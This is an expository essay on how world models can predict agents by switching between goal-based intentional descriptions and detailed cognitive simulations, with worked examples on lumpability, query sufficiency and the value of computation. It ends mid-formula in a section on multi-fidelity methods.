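# World models that add detail about agents only when a question requires it

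## Two ways to predict what an agent will do

A world model is the part of a system that represents how the world works, and the system uses it to make predictions. A weather service's world model is a simulated atmosphere. A person has one too, mostly unspoken, which is how she knows that a glass pushed off a table will break. A query is a question put to a world model, together with the evidence supplied with it. An example is whether it will rain by Friday, given this morning's pressure readings. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write a query as a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is the thing in question. The answer is a probability for y given x.

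The answers to many queries depend on what somebody will decide. Whether a bridge opens next year depends on the soil under it, but also on how people vote and whether the contractor abandons the job. So to answer questions about bridges well, a world model needs some way to predict agents, meaning anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program.

An intentional description predicts an agent's actions from its goals, its beliefs and the assumption that it is roughly rational. For example, if a colleague wants to get home and believes her train leaves at six, she will probably leave the office at about half past five. A cognitive simulation instead steps through the agent's perception, memory and deliberation to predict the action. This takes much more computation, with no benefit when the question is only when she will leave. But her goals and beliefs are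 not enough to predict whether she will forget her umbrella. They imply that she will take it, since she wants it and knows where it is, yet people forget umbrellas anyway. Predicting when this will happen requires some information about what catches her eye on the way out and what is on her mind.

### Three stances toward a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways a human opponent can predict a chess computer's next move, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward to its next move. This is possible in principle but not in practice, because there are too many variables. From the design stance, the opponent reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part does its job. A part can be as large as a component that generates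 strategies or as small as a single transistor, so the design stance can be taken at several levels of detail. The intentional stance takes little work by comparison. The opponent ignores the machine's insides and asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the information it has, and the constraints set by the rules and the position. Dennett wrote that the best chess programs in 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way.

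*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects it to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. By default, the predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available and, if it is a person, that it has the usual wants, such as food, comfort and staying alive. These defaults supply most of the description without any inspection of the agent, and only unusual beliefs and desires need a separate explanation.

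The intentional stance predicts behavior well in broad terms but poorly in detail. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. We can use the stance to identify those moves, but not necessarily the one the opponent will play. Dennett concedes that it won't predict a stock trader's exact orders for the day, though it may predict with high confidence that the trader won't buy utilities.

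Each higher stance adds an assumption. Design-stance predictions assume that nothing is broken, and intentional predictions also assume that the design is good. When an assumption fails, we drop to a lower stance. For example, to predict what an alarm clock does when someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we go back to physics. With people, we do this more gradually. If a man does something baffling, we first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or wants something we hadn't thought of, and only then question his rationality. Dennett argues that as exceptions accumulate, intentional prediction gets more cumbersome, until the predictor gives up the assumption of rationality and is in effect working from the design stance. Switching stances involves no inconsistency. One person can take the intentional stance toward the computer while playing against it, the design stance while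 rewriting its program, and the physical stance while repairing it.

Besides failure, the other reason to change stance is the amount of calculation a prediction takes. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) treats choosing a stance as a tradeoff between accuracy and calculation. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick comes at him, but tracing the light from brick to eye and the signals from eye to muscle is, and will remain, intractable. Dennett then imagines two gamblers who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found more order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Jones may still get just as rich, or richer, by placing more bets. Which method is better depends on how quickly each gambler can calculate, how dangerous errors are and how much effort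 there is to spare. Dennett holds that, in general, when predictions from a lower and a higher stance conflict, those from the lower stance are more accurate but usually take an impractical amount of computation.

### Goals and rationality as a formula

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have turned the intentional stance into arithmetic. The standard version is

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

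Here s is the situation, a is an action open to the agent and g is the agent's goal. Q, the value of the action, is how well the agent can expect to do if it takes that action and then continues toward the goal. Q is often the negative of the expected cost. The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number β is the agent's degree of rationality. At β = 0 the agent picks an action at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best one.

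Suppose a pedestrian at a fork wants to reach a café that is two minutes away by the left path and four by the right. With β = 1 (per minute), the probability that she goes left is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or about 0.88. With β = 0.2 it falls to 0.60, and with β = 5 it is above 0.9999.

Usually, though, the predictor sees what the agent does and has to guess the goal. Inverse planning is the name for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make its observed actions sensible. For goals, it takes one step of Bayes' rule:

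P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g | s)

The first factor on the right is the formula above, and the second is the probability of each goal before the agent moved. Suppose the pedestrian might instead be going to a library, four minutes away by the left path and two by the right, and that the two destinations are equally likely beforehand. If she turns left, the probability that she is going to the café rises from 0.5 to 0.88 at β = 1. One predicts her next action by averaging over the goals that remain possible. If another fork offers the same choice, she goes left with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

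Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's own judgments follow this calculation. In one experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings tracked the model closely, including when a change to the maze changed what the same movement implied about the goal. A dot going around a solid wall might equally well have been heading for goal A or goal B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants who saw the dot go around the wall rated B less likely, as they should if they expect agents to take efficient routes.

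The same paper also shows how β can end up accounting for behaviour that a model cannot otherwise explain. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows her only one fixed goal can explain the turn only by a low β, which means that she walks erratically. A model in which goals can change has a better explanation, that she changed her mind, and a model with subgoals has another, that she had dropped off a letter and was now free to go. Of the versions that Baker and colleagues compared, the one with changing goals fitted people's judgments best in the first experiment. A low β may therefore mean that the agent really is careless, or that the description leaves out something systematic, which then shows up as noise. Jones is in this position in the betting story, and the simple description alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

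For simplicity, Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs match the facts. More recent models infer beliefs as well. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) use the same exponential formula, with negative costs in place of values, and apply Bayes' rule to pairs of a goal and a belief, such as which treasure chest a character is after and which wizard it thinks holds the key. Other work formalizes the stances themselves. For example, in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compute the probability that a system is an agent at all.

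### Stepping through the agent's thinking

Unlike these formulas, a cognitive simulation includes steps at which the agent looks at something, remembers something or gets tired of trying. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026), a recent working example, simulates people using desktop computers through calls to a large language model.

Each cycle of COGENT starts with a screenshot. A perception step picks out the regions that the simulated user notices, a retrieval step finds stored knowledge about them, and a comprehension step interprets the situation. Control steps then check whether the task is finished, update states such as frustration, and either keep the current intention or choose to rest, ask for help or give up. The program then lists candidate actions, selects one and carries it out, and the next screenshot shows the result.

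In one demonstration, the simulated user tries to open a report that is unavailable at first. With low initial frustration it tries again and succeeds, while with high initial frustration it asks for help after one try. The goal is the same in both runs, and an intentional description that lists only goals and beliefs can't account for the difference. In another demonstration, a user who doesn't know the icons needs six inputs to open the file manager, while one who knows them needs a single click. An intentional description can explain part of this, since what the user knows about the icons is a matter of belief. It would correctly predict some searching but would have trouble predicting the order of the wrong clicks. Chi and colleagues recorded one run per condition, so the demonstrations illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about how real users behave.

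Their comparison with recorded human behaviour is better evidence. On 1,208 actions that people took in 100 computer tasks, COGENT predicted 59.8% exactly, against 53.7% for the same language model directly prompted to imitate a user, a gain of about six points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.2). Nobody wrote down a goal and a β for the directly prompted model, so it isn't an intentional description in the strict sense, and the result doesn't measure the gap between the two methods. It does suggest that explicit steps for perception and memory can improve predictions of a person's next action, though perhaps only modestly. Simulating the inner states accurately is harder. When Chi and colleagues compared the simulated states with people's reports of their own effort, frustration and other states, the pattern of correlations among the states was about right, but the strengths of those correlations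 and the links from states to behaviour were inaccurate.

A simulation like this takes the design stance toward a mind. It divides the agent into functional parts and assumes that each does its job. The division is incomplete because each part of COGENT still relies on a language model to interpret what it receives. Dennett would call this a loan of intelligence, since the theory has not yet explained how each part works.

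The two methods need quite different inputs. An intentional description needs a list of possible goals, some idea of what the agent knows, and a way to score actions. Defaults supply much of this. A cognitive simulation needs what the agent sees, the facts and procedures in its memory, its lasting traits, and its present state. Most of that is unavailable for a stranger, and a simulation with invented memories may do worse than a crude guess from goals. The simulation also takes more compute. Chi and colleagues gave one of their baselines five separate proposals at every step to match COGENT's compute budget, so the simulation takes roughly five model calls per click, where direct prompting takes one.

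Predicting an agent from its goals and beliefs can still take a lot of computation, however. The exponential formula is quick to evaluate once Q is known, but finding Q means solving the agent's planning problem, and inverse planning means solving it for every goal and belief under consideration. Even for a game on a 12 by 11 grid, Ying and colleagues computed the probabilities for all observable paths in advance and stored them. Dennett also points out that someone using the intentional stance to predict a chess program that plays better than they do may be unable to find the best move, and so cannot predict it. A weak player can still predict that a strong program will win. The intentional stance therefore takes the least computation when the agent's problem is easy or the query is about the outcome rather than the route.

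### One model with both descriptions

A world model could hold both an intentional description and a cognitive simulation of the same agent and choose between them for each query. It would answer "Will she be on the six o'clock train?" from the colleague's goals, and when asked about the umbrella it would start to fill in what she sees on her way out. It is an open question whether this arrangement is worth having, and whether a system with limited computing power would arrive at it. Dennett gives some reason for doubt, because on his account evolution and culture typically set the balance between accuracy and effort in nature, and individuals seldom choose it deliberately case by case.

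But one of Dennett's own examples shows how a fixed choice of stance can fail. Brown and Jones each have an intentional interpretation of a woman called Ella, and over the long run they predict her behavior about equally well. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones does not. Dennett allows that closer attention to the details beforehand might have settled the question, but that would have meant dropping to a lower stance, and both men had agreed to treat such details as noise for the sake of practical prediction. Ignoring the details is a reasonable policy across all their bets about Ella, including what she orders for dinner. It is a terrible policy for predicting whether she will kill herself, and a good average record does not reveal the problem.

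The choice also matters for proposals to build AI that predicts agents without being one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, and argue that a system can model agents without being an agent. It is easy to believe that the system contains nothing much like a person if it predicts people from their goals and rough rationality. But if it simulates their deliberation when queries are hard, an inspection that covers only easy queries would miss the computations in dispute.

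## What resolution means and when a question needs more of it

The resolution of a model is how finely it distinguishes the states of the thing it describes. A coarse model of an office worker might record only whether she is at her desk or has gone home. A finer one might also record whether she is rested or tired. Merging combines the finer states "at her desk, rested" and "at her desk, tired" into the coarse state "at her desk". Formally, a level of resolution is a map π that sends each fine state x to a coarse state π(x), and the fine states that share a coarse state form a block. Refinement goes in the opposite direction from merging, moving from a coarser to a finer description of the same agent while a query is being answered.

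Merging states always shortens the list, but a model may not be able to run on the merged states alone. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) gives a test for whether it can. Let φ be the rule that moves the fine states forward one step, and let π be the map that merges them. The coarse model can run on its own if there is a coarse rule ψ such that πφ = ψπ, which means that running the fine model and then merging gives the same result as merging first and then running the coarse model. If no rule satisfies this exactly, the largest gap between the two sides, over the states one cares about, measures the coarse model's error.

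### When merging loses nothing

Since people's behaviour is uncertain, the fine model usually gives probabilities. The standard tool is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition under which merging is harmless. For every pair of blocks A and B, all the fine states in A must have the same probability of moving into B:

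P(next state in B | x) = P(next state in B | x′) for all x and x′ in A

These shared values are then the coarse model's transition probabilities, and the chain is lumpable for that grouping. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the strong form of the theorem, which states that the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting mix of fine states if and only if the condition holds.

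Suppose that in any hour the worker goes home with probability 0.2, whether she is rested or tired. A model that merges these two conditions into a single "at her desk" state, which she leaves with probability 0.2, is exact. It doesn't matter how often she gets tired or recovers, because those changes happen within the merged state.

Now suppose she leaves with probability 0.1 per hour if rested and 0.5 if tired, that both are equally likely at the start, and that she stays in whichever state she began. The chance that she leaves in the first hour is 0.30. If she is still there an hour later, she is more likely to be rested, so the chance falls to 0.24 in the second hour and, for the same reason, to 0.19 in the third. Because no single chance of leaving applies whenever she is "at her desk", the merged model would have to track how long she has been there, while the fine model needs only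 her present state.

Exact lumpability is rare. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that, for a given grouping, the lumpable chains are a null set. Transition probabilities picked at random would therefore meet the condition with probability zero. In practice, modellers look for groupings that nearly meet it and accept some error.

Real systems aren't picked at random, though, and symmetry can make them lumpable. Atay and colleagues give a symmetry condition for lumpability with populations of interacting agents in mind. Suppose each of 100 office workers favours one of two lunch places, and at each step one worker, chosen at random, copies another. If 30 favour the first place, the chance that the number rises to 31 is 70/100 × 30/99, or about 0.21, no matter which 30 they are. A model of the office can therefore keep only the count. But if people copy only those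 who sit near them, the chance also depends on whether the 30 sit together, so the count is not enough.

Discarded detail can show up as noise, as it does in the low β of a model that allows only one fixed goal. Atay and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the fine-grained system is deterministic, because a coarse state no longer determines what happens next. Discarding detail can also reduce noise, as when the average of many unpredictable people is steady.

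### Enough detail for one question

Lumpability is a strict standard because it covers every later forecast about the coarse states. Most queries ask for one thing. Atay and colleagues note that a chain can be lumpable under one grouping and not under another, so whether a coarse model works depends on the property in question. The same holds for a single outcome y. A coarse description is sufficient for a query about y if

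P(y | x) = P(y | x′) whenever π(x) = π(x′)

In that case, nothing we could learn about the fine state would change the forecast, as long as the evidence bears on y only through the agent's state.

Suppose the office worker arrives each morning either rested or tired, with equal probability, and the coarse model merges these two states. She buys coffee with probability 0.9 in either state. The coarse model is therefore sufficient for predicting whether she buys coffee, because knowing whether she is rested or tired would not change the probability.

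Then someone changes the sign outside a meeting room. A rested worker notices the change with probability 0.8 and a tired one with probability 0.1, so the coarse forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Suppose the query also includes a remark that she was up with a sick child, and that such a remark is nine times as likely from a tired worker as from a rested one. The probability that she is tired then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the fine forecast falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The coarse model has no state that the remark could affect, so its forecast stays at 0.45.

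Without the remark, the fine model's forecast is also 0.45. The model distinguishes two kinds of morning, but it has no information about which kind this is, so averaging over them gives the same number as the coarse model. Refinement therefore improves a forecast only if the coarse forecast is biased or the query includes evidence that the coarse model can't use.

Such evidence can also improve a forecast only up to a limit. Atay and colleagues measure the information that the fine state carries about the coarse future once the present coarse state is known. The corresponding quantity is zero for the coffee query and about 0.40 bits for the sign query, where a forecast of 0.45 leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether she was tired would therefore still leave more than half of that uncertainty.

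Bias is easiest to see when the coarse model is an intentional description, which uses only the agent's goals and beliefs. Such a model makes a lapse look unlikely, as with the colleague's umbrella, and might put the chance that the worker notices the sign at 0.95. A model of her attention would lower this to 0.45, even without any evidence about last night.

Bias can also go undetected until a query combines two events. Suppose there are two changed signs and that, given her state, noticing one has no effect on noticing the other. The coarse model correctly gives 0.45 for each sign, but if it treats them as independent, it gives 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, for noticing both. The fine model gives 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1², or about 0.33, because someone who notices one sign is probably rested and so likely to notice the other. Testing the coarse model on one sign at a time would not reveal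 this error.

The coarse model can learn to use some evidence directly, without refinement. For example, it could store a probability of 0.17 that people who mention a bad night notice new signs, with no state for tiredness. This works well for evidence that comes up often. But many kinds of evidence suggest tiredness (a red-eye flight, a double shift, a new baby), and tired people do many things badly. Linking ten kinds of evidence directly to ten kinds of behaviour takes 100 entries, while linking both to a "tired" state takes 20.

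### Three ways to adapt the resolution

A system can adapt its resolution by keeping several complete models of the same agent, each at a fixed level of detail, and picking one for each query, much as Dennett's predictor picks a stance. Its designers can test every level beforehand, but a query may need a distinction that falls between levels. The sign query needs one extra variable, and a system whose only alternative to goals and beliefs is a full cognitive simulation would have to simulate the whole walk from the lift.

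Alternatively, the system can keep one model and add variables to it, for example by splitting "at her desk" into a rested and a tired version. AutoToM, a program that infers people's mental states, works roughly like this. Such a system adds only what the query requires, but it needs a stock of candidate variables and information about how each one affects behaviour.

A more radical option is to keep no standing model of the agent and build a small one for each query. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people reason this way. Ideally, a reasoner would answer a question using everything she knows, but that is usually intractable and wasteful, since little of what she knows matters to any one question. They suggest that she instead retrieves the relevant knowledge, builds a small model from it and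 reasons carefully inside that model.

Their program does this in stages. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first translates the observations and questions into code, with placeholders for undefined terms. It then writes relevant background in ordinary English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which. It uses this to define the placeholders in a probabilistic program, which is a program whose quantities are random. A general inference routine runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and calculates the answers from the rest.

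Wong and colleagues tested the program on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story reported who had beaten whom and came with eight questions about how strong certain athletes were, how hard they had tried in a given match (or, in the biathlon, how accurately they had shot), and who would win next. In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories explained how the quantities interact. In the second, with 80, they only named the quantities. For the third, 20 people wrote remarks that would change their own predictions, and 20 others judged the stories with those remarks added.

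The third experiment is the most relevant to refinement because the remarks introduced variables that nobody had planned for. After a remark about an energy drink, one generated program multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. Another multiplied it by 0.7 from that match on, after a remark about a pulled shoulder muscle. A model of a story without such remarks didn't need these variables, just as a model of the office worker doesn't need a "tired" state until somebody mentions the bad night.

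In all three experiments, the program's average answers generally agreed with the participants' about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They also matched the participants' answers better than those the same language model gave directly or after written reasoning, except in the biathlon, where the methods did about equally well. The gap was largest in the third experiment. On its own, the language model tended to change its answers too much after a surprising result. For example, a single loss by a fast runner could reverse its estimate of who was faster.

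This is fairly good evidence that a system can build small models on demand, though the third experiment had only 20 judges and the standard was agreement with people rather than correctness. Wong and colleagues also expect newer reasoning models to do better at these tasks, both alone and as part of their system. Two of the system's limits matter more here. It couldn't handle remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example with events ordered in time, so it could add variables more easily than new kinds of structure. And although the theory involves weighing a model's accuracy against the computation needed to run it, the final check was only whether each model ran, so the amount of detail depended on what the language model happened to write.

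### Choosing a description by its fit to behaviour

All these methods fit the description to the query, but we can also fit it to the system by asking which kind of description best explains the system's behaviour so far. Orseau and colleagues do this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description is a table of reactions that gives the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An "agent" description says that the triangle wants to reach a certain balloon and usually takes one of the best moves towards it. They average over all the descriptions of each kind, give the two kinds equal prior probability, and apply Bayes' rule.

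When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were over 900 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple table of reactions would hardly ever have got it there. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another balloon. It looked more like a device when the calculation assumed a fixed goal, but it was clearly an agent once the calculation allowed occasional changes of goal.

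The result is a conclusion about the triangle that applies to every later question until new behaviour changes it. With adaptive resolution, the choice of model also depends on the question. The office worker's record might clearly support a model with rested and tired states, but the coffee query still wouldn't need one. The device and agent descriptions are also competing explanations, whereas the coarse and fine models of the worker can both be correct, since merging states in the fine model produces the coarse one.

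It is also doubtful that agents and devices are separate classes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat a system as an agent whether or not it is one. They start from the system's outward behaviour and look for a goal, and an environment the system might believe it is in, that would make this behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial.

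McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a stronger result for deterministic systems in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They show that some combination of goal and environment makes the system's actual behaviour the only optimal one. Their proof constructs an imaginary world in which the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it sticks to its actual behaviour. Any deviation makes success permanently impossible. On this reading, the circling triangle is a perfectly rational agent that believes it must keep circling or fail. McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone may not separate agents from non-agents even in principle, which they say calls into question the approach of Orseau and colleagues.

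Orseau and colleagues exclude such contrived goals from their experiments by allowing only four goals. In the general version of their theory, a goal loses weight as its description gets longer, which counts against any goal that has to list the whole behaviour. But for one variant, which penalises devices for computing time, they suggest doubling the length penalty on agents, since otherwise everything might look like an agent. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on the penalties the observer chooses, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

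The objection matters little for prediction. An intentional description is useful because it is short, and a goal that amounts to "do exactly what it does" is as long as the behaviour itself and gives the predictor no new information. McGregor and colleagues grant that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are more natural or useful than others. The objection is more serious for anyone who claims that some computation is objectively not an agent.

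### Predictions that may have no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no essentially faster way to find its state after a million steps than to run it for a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that such processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are hard to model. If human deliberation is one of them, it might seem that no description that takes less computation could replace the full simulation.

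Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found that this doesn't follow. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, merged the possible patterns of a block into fewer states, and searched for a rule that would update the merged row so that it always matched the original. This is the condition πφ = ψπ again, except that one coarse step covers several fine ones. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

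Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one divides the row into blocks of three cells and records only whether each block is entirely black, the merged row follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges until they disappear. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a small change to the starting row of rule 146 can have effects that spread without limit in space and time without altering the merged row. Sensitivity to small changes therefore doesn't make every question about a system hard.

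Some of these successes are less impressive. Rule 110 can perform any computation a computer can, and it is the only elementary rule known to be irreducible. Its simplest coarse version tracks whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. The rule never produces that pattern, so after the start the answer is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial and offer a better example, a 14-colour automaton that is equally powerful. If the gaps in its rule table are filled suitably, it has a coarse version that correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. Their numerical experiments also suggest that nearly every automaton has an exact coarse description if the blocks are large enough, but they have not proved this.

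Israeli and Goldenfeld, however, were free to look for any merging that worked, while a world model has to answer the query it gets. On their account, the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and the observer can only choose among those. If a query depends on a distinction that all of them erase, running the fine model may be the only option. So it makes little sense to ask whether rule 146 is predictable in general, since the fate of its solid black regions is easy to predict but the rest of the row may not be.

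Nobody has shown that human deliberation is irreducible, and a forecast of 0.45 requires much less than predicting an exact future state. Even a prediction that takes a lot of computation doesn't have to follow the agent's own steps. Predicting the office worker's answer when she multiplies two six-digit numbers requires multiplying them, but a calculator can do that. There is a reason to follow her own steps when the query is about which mistake she will make.

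## When extra detail is worth its cost

A more detailed description of an agent can improve a forecast, but not always by enough to justify the extra computation. Weighing the improvement against the computation requires a common scale. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed one in their theory of rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action that uses time or energy and may lead to a better choice.

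### The value of a computation

Suppose an office manager has to choose an action a, and U(a | b) is how good that action looks given her beliefs b. She can act now, or she can first carry out a computation c, which may change her beliefs to b′. The value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Each maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over the beliefs that the computation might produce. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting rule, which is to carry out the computation with the highest value, or to stop thinking and act if none has a positive value. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces the idea to Ronald Howard's work on the value of information, although here the information comes from thinking instead of from outside.

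On this definition, a computation has no value if it can't change the manager's choice, however much it improves the manager's beliefs. In the example of the office worker and the changed sign, the coarse model gives a probability of 0.45 that the worker notices the sign. The fine model, which can use the remark about the sick child, gives 0.17. Suppose a missed sign costs the manager 10 and a reminder costs 3. The expected cost of not sending a reminder is 5.5 under the coarse model and 8.3 under the fine one, so the manager should send it either way and gains nothing from the refinement. If a reminder costs 7, the manager should send it only on the fine forecast, and refinement saves an expected 1.3.

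A world model often has to answer without knowing what anyone will do with the answer, so it needs a general measure of how good a forecast is. A common choice is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If 0.17 is the right probability, the expected log loss is 0.632 nats for the coarse forecast and 0.456 for the fine one, so refinement saves 0.176. The rule for a world model is then to refine when

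expected reduction in loss > λ × extra computation

where λ is the price of a unit of computation in nats.

A system that follows this rule is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited computation by weighing the quality of an answer against the computation it requires. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the same tradeoff to explain human thought, in an approach they call resource-rational analysis. They ask which mental strategy would be best for a mind with certain limits and compare it with what people do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) expresses the tradeoff as the expected utility of the choice that a computation leads to, minus the computation's cost. It suggests that limited computation explains why people look error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists.

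Calculating the exact value of a computation is usually intractable, because a computation may be useful only for the later ones it makes possible. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, the myopic value, which assumes that thinking stops right after the computation in question. This shortcut can fail when two additions to a model help only together. For example, adding a "tired" state to the model of the office worker leaves the sign forecast at 0.45 until the model can also link the remark to tiredness. The link is useless without the state, so a myopic rule would reject both additions.

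*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* looks for the program that performs best overall on a given machine, whereas earlier work looked for the right deliberation for each decision. The program includes a rule of thumb for when to deliberate longer, and this rule only has to work well on average. Average performance is also a sensible standard for a world model that adds detail for only some queries.

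### What switching saves

Suppose the coarse model uses 1 unit of computation per query, refinement uses 100 more, and we count each unit as a loss of 0.001 nats. Suppose also that 5% of queries are hard, like the sign query, and gain 0.176 nats from refinement, while the rest, like the coffee query, gain nothing. We can compare three policies by their total loss per query, which is the loss counted for computation plus any avoidable loss that remains.

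- Always using the coarse model costs 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.176, or about 0.0098.
- Always refining costs 101 × 0.001 = 0.101.
- Perfect switching, which refines exactly those queries where the gain exceeds the price, costs 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006.

Switching therefore cuts the cost of the coarse policy by almost 40%, while refining everything multiplies it by ten. The ranking depends on the price and on the share of hard queries:

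| Price per unit (nats) | Hard queries | Always coarse | Always refine | Perfect switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.0098 | 0.101 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 0.001 | 80% | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| 0.00005 | 5% | 0.0089 | 0.0051 | 0.0003 |
| 0.002 | 5% | 0.0108 | 0.202 | 0.0108 |

At a refinement penalty of 0.001, always refining beats always using the coarse model when more than 57% of queries are hard. When 5% are hard, always refining is better only if the penalty is below about 0.00009. Above 0.00176, the penalty outweighs the benefit of refining even a hard query, so perfect switching always uses the coarse model.

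The same 57% applies to a single query. If refinement carries a penalty of 0.1 nats and saves 0.176 nats on a hard query, it is worthwhile when the probability that the query is hard exceeds 0.1/0.176. A system that knows only that 5% of its queries are hard should refine none of them. It gains from having both descriptions only if something about a query can raise that probability from 5% to above 57%.

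Whether extra detail is worthwhile depends on how much errors matter. If they matter eleven or twelve times as much, the burden of each unit of detail falls by the same factor relative to the harm from errors. When 5% of queries are hard, that is enough to make refining everything better than refining nothing. The two gamblers in Dennett's story about Ella ignore this difference in stakes when they apply the same level of detail to what she orders for dinner and to whether she will kill herself.

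Perfect switching assumes that the system recognises hard queries without error and without using any computation. Real triggers make mistakes and take computation to run. Horvitz (2021), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, points out that resources spent on deciding how to solve a problem are no longer available for solving it. In the first row of the table, switching saves 0.0038 nats per query over the coarse policy, equivalent to 3.8 units of computation. A check that uses 4 units on every query would cancel the whole saving, even if it never made a mistake.

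The calculation also assumes that the fine forecast is right. Suppose the true probability is 0.17, but the fine model exaggerates the effect of a bad night and gives 0.05. Refinement then improves the forecast by only 0.080 nats, less than the penalty of 0.1 for the added detail. If the fine model gives 0.02, its forecast is worse than the coarse 0.45. Cognitive simulations could well make such errors. COGENT, the program that simulates computer users, predicted only about 60% of people's actions exactly.

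### Three ways to combine a cheap model with a costly one

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a detailed simulation of the air around a wing takes a lot of computation and a designer may need thousands of runs. A multi-fidelity method combines a fast, less accurate model with a slower, more accurate one. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) divides these methods into adaptation, fusion and filtering.

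Adaptation uses results from the detailed model to correct the coarse one as the work goes on. For example, if the detailed model of the office workers gives 0.45 where the coarse one gives 0.95, the system can subtract 0.5 from later coarse forecasts of the same kind, or multiply them by 0.47. Similar queries then need no refinement, provided the coarse model's error is consistent across them.

Fusion runs both models and combines their outputs. Suppose the query is what share of a large workforce will notice the new sign, and the system has 10,000 units to spend. If the fine model costs 100 units per worker, it can cover 100 workers. Fusion would instead run the fine model on 83 workers and the coarse one on 1,700, including the same 83. The estimate is

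F₈₃ + α(C₁₇₀₀ − C₈₃)

F is the average fine forecast, C is the average coarse forecast, and the subscript gives the number of workers. The part in brackets corrects for the chance that the 83 workers are unusual. If the coarse model's forecasts are 0.3 too high for everyone, the error appears in both coarse averages and cancels. The weight α is the correlation between the two models' forecasts, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations.

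For one coarse model, Peherstorfer and colleagues give the mean squared error of the fused estimate, as a fraction of the error from spending the same budget on the fine model alone, as

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))²

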